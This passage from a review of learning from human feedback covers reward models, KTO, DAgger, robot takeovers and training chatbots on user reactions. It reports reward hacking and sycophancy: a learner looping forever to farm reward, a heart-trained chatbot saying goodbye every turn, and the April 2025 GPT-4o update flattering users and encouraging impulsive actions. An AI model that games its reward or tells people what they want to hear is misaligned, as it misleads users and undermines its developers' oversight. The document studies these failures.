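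The harm comes from errors in the overall level of the scores. In the example of the robot that loses 1 point per move, a step toward the goal should score 0 and a step away −2. Suppose the program learns 1.2 and −0.8 instead, which fits the comparisons just as well. Stepping forward and back then earns 0.4 in total, so a learner that maximizes the sum of its scores repeats this forever and never reaches the goal. If the learner instead takes the action with the highest score at each step, it goes straight to the goal. Knox and colleagues consider this the proper way to use an advantage.

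This gives a new interpretation of how developers train chatbots. Knox and colleagues call the usual choice of γ = 0 unexplained, since a conversation has many turns. But if raters judge by regret, their choice already reflects how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, and picking the reply with the highest score is correct without any assumption about γ. The program is the same under either interpretation. TAMER's designers similarly assumed that a trainer has already considered an action's consequences.

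The argument explains why a method with a doubtful assumption works so well, but its human evidence comes from people watching a van on a grid. A rater who reads one chatbot reply may have little idea where the conversation will go. In that case the score is closer to an immediate reward, and ignoring later turns would be a mistake.

### Ratings and groups of clips

Ratings can give more information per answer than comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method in which a person puts each clip into a class such as bad, neutral or good. The program takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted return, and measures how far the ranks are from the ratings. If it swaps the bad clip and the neutral one, each is one rank off and the average squared error is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. The method uses only the order of the classes,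 so it doesn't assume that "good" is as far above "neutral" as "neutral" is above "bad".

In six simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, and its final results were significantly better in four of the tasks. All the methods received the same number of answers, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. But a program calculated the ratings from the true reward by a fixed standard, so the test left out the main weakness of human ratings, which is that people's standards change. Eight people later rated clips in widely differing ways, and R4 did better with their ratings than an older rating method did, but nobody in that study made comparisons. The results justify using R4 where ratings are already available, but they don't show that people teach better by rating than by comparing. Ji and Chen's work with the 50 GUIDE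 trainers is closer to a test on human data. In that work, turning drifting ratings into comparisons helped in some cases and not in others.

Letting people compare groups of behaviors is another way to get more information from each answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips in a tree, with similar behaviors on nearby branches. The user picks two groups and says which is better, and the program turns that answer into many pairwise preferences. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated robot to hop forward, spending 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise one.

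With groups, participants gave 86.7 percent more preferences in the same time, and 10.8 percent of these were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent for pairs. The policy learned from groups was better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that this result is statistically significant, because the study had so few people, and chance alone would produce it fairly often. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding. The study supports the claim that groups are faster for experts, but it only suggests that they lead to better behavior.

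In simulations that limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups of clips selected by the program did worse than pairs. Groups selected by a simulated user did slightly better than pairs, but not significantly. So any benefit from using groups seems to depend on collecting more preferences or on a person choosing informative ones. However, the simulated user chose groups by looking at the clips' true rewards, which a real person can't see.

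### Single approvals for language models

Some methods for language models have gone back to judging one behavior at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each reply. It takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each reply, the program calculates

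r = ln(probability under the current model ÷ probability under the starting model)

A reply that has become twice as likely has r = 0.69. The reference point z is the average of r over the replies the current model would give. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable reply

σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable one

The difference r − z has the same form as an advantage, since it compares one reply with the model's average. But r is computed from the model's own probabilities, not from a person's rating. σ is steep when r is near the reference point z and flat far from it, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. This protects the model from mistaken labels but may also keep it from learning difficult things that were labeled correctly.

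Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO did as well as DPO or better across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 percent after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO. An even simpler method, which gave preferred replies +1 and rejected ones −1, matched DPO on all but the largest model.

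These results are surprising if comparisons are valuable because they come in pairs. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels by splitting comparisons, calling the preferred reply desirable and the other undesirable, so they checked whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs. With only one reply per prompt, and 72 percent less data, KTO beat the reference replies 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so this is stronger evidence that KTO is about as good as DPO than that it is better. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the desirable replies and gave the remaining ones more weight. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) and *SLIME* (2026) both present KTO as suitable for data in which one label is much rarer than the other.

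The experiments show that a program can learn from people's judgments without being given both replies together, but the people making those judgments may still need to compare two replies. In most of this data, a reply was labeled "desirable" because it had beaten another answer to the same prompt, so the comparison had already removed much of the effect of personal standards. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen only one reply, and her approval depends on what she expected from it.

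## How learning from reward differs from learning from fixed demonstrations

A person who gives a thumbs-up, presses a reward key or chooses between two clips is judging behavior that she did not produce, whereas a demonstrator provides an example of the behavior herself. The timing usually differs too, since TAMER's trainer responds while the learner is acting and most demonstrators finish before the learner starts. However, some methods collect judgments before the learner starts, and others collect demonstrations while it is acting.

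| | Before the learner starts | In response to what the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Labels on recorded Pac-Man games, as in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment | TAMER |
| Example | Behavior cloning | DAgger |

Some methods have features of both kinds of learning. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) mention a 2010 system by Judah and colleagues in which a critic labels the learner's own actions as good or bad, but after a period of practice rather than live.

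The distinction matters because the best-known problem with fixed demonstrations comes from their timing. It would remain if the person had supplied verdicts.

### Behavior cloning and compounding error

In *behavior cloning*, a program learns from recordings to predict an expert's action in each state, then takes that action itself. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the learner doesn't have to act during training. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail this way. Its training images came from cameras mounted on a hiker, and each was labeled with the direction the hiker walked.

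When a program copies demonstrations, its mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a driver who never leaves the road. At each step on the road, it makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001, and a mistake takes it onto the grass. No recording shows how to get back, so it stays there for the rest of the trip. On a trip of T steps, the chance of a mistake is about εT, and a mistake leaves the car on the grass for half the trip on average. The expected number of steps on the grass is therefore about εT × T/2, which grows with the square of T. If the car could get back onto the road after one bad step, the expected number would be only εT.

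| Length of the trip | Expected cost if the car never gets back | Expected cost if it gets back after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 1 |

From the first row to the second, the trip becomes ten times as long, and the time spent on the grass by a car that never gets back rises about 89-fold. This growth slows on very long trips, because the car can't spend more than the whole trip on the grass.

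This is known as *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copier errs with average probability ε in the states the expert visits, then

copier's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

In some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast, so knowing ε alone cannot guarantee anything much better.

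Labeling recorded behavior leaves a similar gap, since labels on recorded Pac-Man games cover only the positions in those games. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a similar gap led to the endless volleys in *Pong*.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns a policy from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts, and the expert gives the action she would have taken in each state it reached. The program adds these answers to its earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. In the driving example, the car drifts onto the grass in the first round, the expert answers "steer left", and later policies can steer back to the road.

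The new bound depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Consider a trip in which the learner drives the first 40 steps and the expert the rest, and another in which the learner drives 41. The two differ in one decision. The learner gets that decision wrong with some probability, and the mistake costs at most u. Adding up these differences, from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learner, gives

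learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

If the expert needs three steps to get back onto the road, u is about 3. On a 100-step trip with ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 0.3, compared with 4.9 for the car that never gets back.

The growth is linear only if u stays small as the task gets longer. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, as on a road along a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. DAgger also needs enough rounds and a policy that can match the expert in all the collected states. These states are more varied than the expert's own, so ε may be higher than it was for the copier. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a person steering in the racing game *Super Tux Kart* and a planning program playing *Super Mario Bros.*, and it did better than earlier methods in both.

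DAgger removes much of the compounding error, and the expert still supplies only examples. Unlike with fixed demonstrations, the expert has to remain available during training.

### A newer analysis of fixed demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that fixed demonstrations are often better than the T² result suggests. They study behavior cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes the learner by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the highest total reward possible in one episode, and N the number of policies the learner can choose from. Leaving out constants, the older and newer bounds on the reward the learner loses relative to the expert are

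older: R × T × log N ÷ n

newer: R × log N ÷ n

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each step earns up to 1 point, so that R = T = 100. With 100 demonstrations and 1,000 candidate policies, the older bound is about 690 points, which is uninformative because the learner can't lose more than 100 points. The newer bound is about 7 points. When R grows with T, as it does here, the newer bound is linear in T, like DAgger's.

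The T²ε bound is still correct, but it takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how much the learner loses for a given number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so it can also make the learner more accurate at each step.

Their result requires that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the expert's policy is among the candidate policies, and that what the learner learns at one step also applies at others. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert during training brings no general improvement over cloning. If the learner must learn a separate rule for every step, the growth is quadratic again and DAgger can help. The growth is also quadratic in general when the expert's choices are partly random, although a condition similar to a small u can make it linear.

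Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*. With rewards scaled to be comparable, longer episodes did not make the copier worse. But the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. People hesitate, vary their movements and react to things the robot's camera doesn't show, so human demonstrations probably violate at least one of the assumptions. Foster and colleagues think the instability of cloning and the benefits of asking the expert are probably real in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

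### What each method asks of the person

Many of the claimed advantages of one method over the other are untested expectations. Knox and Stone, for example, say they "speculate" that giving reward requires less expertise and concentration than demonstrating.

| | Demonstration | Live reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The person must perform the task | She must judge it | Measured in part, since some trainers taught *Bowling* to a level above their own |
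| Interface | Controls made for the task | The same two keys for any task | Follows from the design |
| Mental effort | Probably higher | Probably lower | Conjecture |
| Information | Gives an action at every step | Rates an action already taken | Calculation |
| Safety during teaching | The person is in control | An untrained learner is in control | Follows from the design, with support from a small pilot study |
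| Progress visible to the teacher | Usually only afterwards | Yes | Follows from the design |
| Learner can surpass the teacher | Not by copying alone | Yes | Measured in *Bowling* |

An ideal teacher can convey more information with a demonstrated move than with a reward. On Kermitbot's grid, a demonstration picks one of four directions at each of 19 moves, which gives up to 2 bits per move, and the whole route takes about 15 seconds. Pressing one of two reward keys gives at most 1 bit. If the robot tries the directions in a cell in random order and the trainer judges each one correctly, it needs 2.25 judgments on average to identify the right one. With 1,000 possible actions, it would need about 500, unless it could generalize from one action to similar ones. A demonstrator would still need to show only one action. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a demonstrator spends much of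 her time on things the learner could already do, while a trainer watching the learner can concentrate on its mistakes.

Safety depends on who is in control. DAgger's early policies can crash, as a TAMER learner can. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the actions in the first rounds, though mainly to avoid collecting data in irrelevant states. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocks catastrophic actions and the program treats each block as feedback.

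Behavior cloning trains a learner to copy the expert's actions, so it does not search for better ones. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function that the demonstrated behavior maximizes, then searches for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. If the inferred reward captures the goal, the learner may find a better way to reach it than the demonstrator did.

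### A direct comparison

Knox, Taylor and Stone had 16 undergraduates in a first computer science course teach the same two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and mountain car, both by demonstration and by reward. Each student practiced and then taught with one method before doing the same with the other, and a coin toss decided the order. The programs differed only in that one predicted the student's action and the other, a TAMER learner, predicted the student's reward.

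The instructions for rewarding were meant to prevent some habits that complicate human reward. Under these instructions, silence meant the behavior was neutral, and students were not supposed to reward actions they only expected to happen.

Demonstration did better than reward on both tasks, during teaching and when the experimenters tested the learned policies. However, the study was too small to consider statistical significance, and the result depended on how the experimenters ran it. By chance, most students had started with reward (14 of 16 for the pole and 9 of 13 for the car). Reward seemed to benefit more from coming second, and the two methods did almost equally well when each came second. After 11 students, the experimenters began telling people to give feedback often. Reward training improved, but oddly, so did the demonstrations. In Knox and Stone's earlier mountain-car experiment,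 where trainers had more preparation and heard the high scores, the cars had also performed much closer to the demonstrators during reward training.

The study gives some support to the idea that watching the learner helps the teacher. In mountain car, policies learned from demonstrations did much worse than the demonstrations, and the students could not see this while teaching. Policies learned from reward performed about as well as the behavior students had just watched. In the pole task, the gap between a policy's performance and what students had demonstrated or watched was about the same size for both methods, but policies learned from reward did better than the behavior students had watched.

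Knox and colleagues also came to suspect that students who didn't know a task worked out a good strategy more easily by performing it than by giving rewards. The researchers had expected rewarding to require less knowledge of the task. They tentatively advise people to perform a new task, or watch someone do it well, before teaching it by reward.

Both tasks have two or three actions that anyone can select from a keyboard, which favors demonstration. The study does not show which method is better for a robot that people can judge but not control. It also changed both what people supplied and when they supplied it. Krening and Feigh's experiment, in which people taught either by naming actions or by calling them right or wrong, comes closer to isolating the effect of what people supply. Naming actions worked better there, as demonstration did in the first study.

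### Starting with a demonstration and refining with verdicts

A trainer who can give both demonstrations and rewards can combine them. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, used a demonstration to address the local bias that can keep a farsighted robot from ever getting near the goal. On a grid like Kermitbot's, the trainer drove the robot to the goal once. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to turn this drive into a first reward model, which the trainer then corrected with ordinary rewards and punishments.

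The robot that had seen a demonstration needed less feedback and fewer moves to learn the best route than one that had not, at all four discount factors tested, from 0 to 0.99. The gain was largest at 0.99. At 0.9 and 0.99, it learned the route in three or four rounds instead of five to eight.

One of the researchers did all the training, ten times for each condition, and knew which robot had seen the demonstration. This trainer gave mostly punishment (between 61 and 82 percent of the feedback), unlike nearly all the ordinary trainers in the Tetris and mountain-car records. The experiment shows what the demonstration added to the feedback, but because no robot learned from the demonstration alone, it can't show how much the feedback helped.

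Demonstrations also combine well with comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe studies by Palan, Bıyık and others in which demonstrations provide a rough estimate of the reward function and comparisons refine it. In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues first trained Atari-playing agents to imitate people, then fitted a reward model to comparisons. They also counted every clip of human play as better than every clip of an agent's play. This adds many comparisons without more human labeling, but they become wrong if the agent outperforms the people it learned from.

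### When a person takes over the controls

Robot developers often let a person watch the robot, take control when it is about to fail and hand control back afterwards. A takeover provides both a demonstration and an evaluation, because the person's actions show how to recover and their decision to step in suggests that the robot was doing something wrong. Not taking over may also be a form of feedback, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a trainer giving no response.

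HG-DAgger, proposed by Kelly and colleagues in 2019, uses only the examples. The program adds the person's actions to its data and imitates them. This assumes that she acts competently from the moment she takes control. Three studies from 2026 question this assumption or the use of takeovers as precise signals of failure.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid robot with dexterous hands that had to erase marks from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. An operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment took over when the robot got into trouble. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hands back or struggled with the robot's awkward position before making progress. When the robot imitated everything they did, as in HG-DAgger, it became hesitant too and did worse on both tasks than a robot trained only on the original demonstrations.

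The researchers therefore trained a network to estimate the total reward still to come at each moment, and used it to mark which actions were worth imitating. Each step subtracts 1 point and a failure subtracts 500. They subtract the 500 points when the operator starts to make progress, not when she takes over. Suppose she fumbles for 40 steps and then finishes the task in 100. If the penalty comes at the start of the takeover, the total from the start of the fumbling is only about −140, so the fumbling scores almost as well as competent work. If the penalty comes after the fumbling, the total is about −640, and the network learns to rate the fumbling as part of the failure.

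With the standard settings, the robot erased 16 of 20 marks (80 percent). It erased 13 when the researchers lengthened the stretch of actions used for the estimates from 16 steps to 50, and 10 when they also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover. The further drop of three marks after they moved the penalty could easily be chance. The evidence for the method as a whole is better. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent with the toaster.

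People are also inconsistent about when they step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The short allowance for reaction time in the water experiment would not correct for this variation.

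GAINS treats a takeover mainly as a judgment of the robot's behavior. The robot gets +10 for completing the task and −1 for the step just before a takeover. Because similar behavior only sometimes leads to a takeover, the program estimates the range of possible returns, not just the average. It then picks the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. In a simulated box-arranging task, it succeeded 94 percent of the time, clearly more often than RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from whether a takeover occurs, and HIL-SERL, which learns only from the corrections. On two physical robots, it reached a success rate of over 90 percent in 35 to 60 minutes and finished faster than people had in their demonstrations.

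In the simulations, people decided only when to intervene, and trained programs supplied the corrections. This helps separate people's judgments from the demonstrations. In two easier tasks, a method that relies more on imitation did about as well as GAINS, probably because the corrections were reliable. In the two tasks where GAINS had a clear lead, however, the correcting programs had been trained with GAINS, which may have helped it. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary how consistent the operators were, so part of its advantage may come from a better learning algorithm and have little to do with when people intervened.

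Late takeovers cause a different problem. If a person grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) report that the expert in their driving experiments sometimes didn't react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. They expect delays to grow as the learner improves and people begin to trust it.

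Their method asks the expert to rate each takeover from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). It then fits a cost function with the Bradley-Terry formula by comparing stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't. A stretch without a takeover counts as better only if the expert was at least as strict then as during the other stretch, since a careless expert might not take over even when the car drives badly. Finally, the car learns to imitate the corrections and to avoid actions with a high predicted cost everywhere else.

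| Method | Highway: runs that ended early | Roundabout: runs that ended early | Roundabout: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 61% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 61% |
| Extra pairwise comparisons | 83% | 32% | 65% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 72% |

EIL is an earlier method that treats driving shortly before a takeover as bad and other driving as good. On the highway it produced the fastest cars, but all of them crashed or left the road. This failure is a reason not to treat a supervisor's silence as approval. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. At an intersection, only slightly fewer runs ended early with the new method than with HG-DAgger (40 versus 45 percent), and the two methods completed the task about equally often.

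Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay using a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert took over early, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. This comparison isolates the effect of delay better than the driving tests, though no person took part.

ROVE extends the blame for a failure past the moment a person takes over from the robot, while Zhu and colleagues look for its causes further back. The two approaches are compatible because the robot's mistake often begins well before the person reacts, and she needs time to settle in before she controls it well. A program that treats the takeover as the boundary between bad and good behavior can therefore misjudge actions both before and after it.

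### One demonstration and no operator

People are unreliable at stepping in, so a program could do it instead. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built AutoSERL, which replaces the human operator with rules based on a single demonstration. The robot learns by trial and error with a reward for success. If its hand strays more than 2 centimeters from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the program moves it back toward a point further along the path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. The program stops intervening once the robot completes a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

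Liu and colleagues compared this with HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a person who took over during training. They measured how long each method needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 test attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Insert a plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
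| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Behavior cloning did far worse on the insertion tasks even with 20 demonstrations, succeeding in 5 of 50 attempts with the USB connector and 2 of 50 with the plug. The AutoSERL robot also became faster than its demonstration, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99. On the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined if the program never stopped intervening, apparently because the robot came to rely on the help.

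These results weaken the case for live human guidance in tasks where a robot hand brings one object to another and a good path is easy to retrace. Each task always started from the same position, except in a further test with the plug, where the starting position varied by 3 centimeters. Liu and colleagues say that a single path can't teach recovery from very varied failures, and they have not tried the method on robots with more complex movements. People also still labeled attempts as successes or failures by hand to provide the rewards.

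## Training language models on their users' reactions

Chatbot users may respond to a poor answer by pressing thumbs down, rephrasing the question, complaining or leaving, and to a good one by pressing thumbs up, saying thanks or carrying on. By the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No company could pay people to compare answers on that scale, so developers would like to train on users' reactions.

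Most chatbot users aren't trying to teach the model anything. They want help with a task, such as writing an email. Each user sees only her own conversations, rarely votes on responses, and may want the opposite of what the next user wants. Kermitbot's trainers, by contrast, knew the task, watched every move and knew that their key presses would change the robot. Cobot, with its 254 trainers, came closest to the chatbot setting, but it learned from each user separately, while a chatbot company usually trains one model for everybody.

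### From a heart to a training signal

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole process of training Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions. They first chose which reaction to use. Users can give a reply a heart by holding a finger on it, and they preferred hearts to thumbs partly because people who gave hearts tended to come back. A new user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

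The second step was to train a reward model, a language model that used a reply and up to ten turns of conversation to predict whether the reply got a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers used a set of a million replies in which they had raised that share to 10 percent. Every reply without a heart was labeled 0, so a correct answer that nobody reacted to had the same label as a bad one. This would do little harm if satisfied users were equally likely to react at any point in any kind of conversation, but hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation.

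The reward model was nevertheless good at predicting hearts. Given one later reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

In the third step, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Two other rewards, for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), came from paid annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues varied only the weight on hearts and gave each version at least a million live prompts.

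| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28 percent increase is about 280 more hearts per million prompts. The smaller increase is about 97 more per million, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 7 to 187.

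The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the share of messages that got a heart rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the old data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn. It replied to one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

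A heart on a farewell is probably thanks for the whole conversation, so the credit assignment problem returns with a much longer delay. Kermitbot's program could spread a key press over the last fraction of a second, but a heart may refer to an answer from ten messages ago, and no distribution of reaction times can identify that answer. Farewells tended to get hearts in conversations that were ending anyway. The goodbyes are not a positive circuit, because the chatbot learned from a score for each reply and did not add up hearts over the conversation. The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal the problem with farewells because it came from versions that nobody had trained to get hearts.

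Han and colleagues also checked whether a reward model can learn from votes on unrelated conversations. They took a set of ordinary comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labeled it good or bad. The resulting model was only about 3 percent less accurate than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But as in the KTO experiments, the labels came from people who had seen both replies.

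### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies, so it probably amplified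 the sycophancy. Memory also made it worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An added signal can have this effect even if the primary one stays the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the model maximizes

primary score + w × thumbs score

the two replies tie when 0.8 + 0.4w = 0.6 + 0.9w, or w = 0.4. With any larger weight on thumbs, flattery wins. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

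The tests before release did not detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had been used as a reward in training the update.

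The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let behavior problems block a release.

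The episode shows that a vote-based reward can be part of a harmful combination and that users' approval in a short test may not reveal the harm. OpenAI reported no comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed.

### Why Meta kept votes out of direct optimization

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, measured by *breadth* (how regularly people use the characters) and *depth* (how much active users use them). The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also fitted models to users' reactions, including thumbs up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

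In a small study, these two predictors mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged predictors of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimization, because a learner could exploit several biases in them.

Two of the biases come from when people vote. Users often don't vote on a clarifying question but do vote on the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favored long answers over asking what the user meant. They also tend to vote at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

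Another bias arises because the share of positive votes differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90 percent of votes are positive in one use and 60 percent in another, with equally many votes in each. A predictor that recognizes only the use will rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the heart predictor's 85 percent may have come from this shortcut, since hearts are also more common in some uses. The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Comparisons avoid both problems because the two replies belong to the same conversation.

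The team instead used the predictors in *rejection sampling*. A program generates several replies to a prompt, ranks them and keeps the best one as an example to imitate if its score is high enough. Predicted thumbs and continuation were additional scores in this ranking. They could influence which of the generated replies the model imitated, but because they were not rewards in reinforcement learning, training could not keep pushing the model toward replies that raised them.

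Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The increases can't be attributed to the use of votes, because the annotators' data and other parts of the training changed too. Engagement is a questionable measure of what is good for users. Neither the heart predictor, which favored goodbyes, nor a continuation predictor, which favors whatever keeps people writing, measures whether the conversation helped anyone.

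### Version 12

Version 12, the release that failed, overfit to the reward model. Before each release, the team measured how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's. Successful versions typically won 50 to 65 percent of these comparisons on prompts from real users. Version 12 won 70.7 percent on user prompts but only 43.7 percent on internal traffic. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed (+0.05 percent).

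Nie and colleagues think training had pushed the model toward replies the reward model could no longer score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keep the rate below 65 percent, ideally around 60. The next three versions did better. The limit is a rule of thumb based mainly on one failure, which the team doesn't attribute specifically to votes.

Reward models also went out of date. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5 percent of the annotators' choices in that batch but only 57.2 percent in the October batch. In a separate test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of older ones raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found that people need to keep judging the learner's current behavior.

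### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with a reply, information that a vote doesn't provide. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from such messages and from users' longer conversation histories, with clear improvements for individual users. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, go further by using no reward model, votes or labels. Their method depends on the model often being able to correct its answer once it has seen the user's complaint.

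Their method, a form of *self-distillation*, has four steps:

1. Take a conversation x, the reply y and the user's next message o from the logs.
2. Show the model x together with o, described as a future message that should guide its answer. The model doesn't write a new reply. The program only computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the old reply now is.
3. Compare this with the token's probability when the model sees only x. The score for token i is

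   Aᵢ = ln(probability given x and o ÷ probability given x)

In both cases the model also sees the reply's earlier tokens. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, without showing the model o.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES" and adds that water is wet, and the user objects. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. The two tokens' scores are 0.12 and −2.3, so the model mainly learns to stop after "YES". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

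This treats the user's message as a comment on the reply, which is how people seemed to use reward in the garden-path experiments. The score also resembles the advantage in COACH, because it depends on the model's current behavior. Once the model has learned to stop after "YES", the objection changes little and the score approaches zero.

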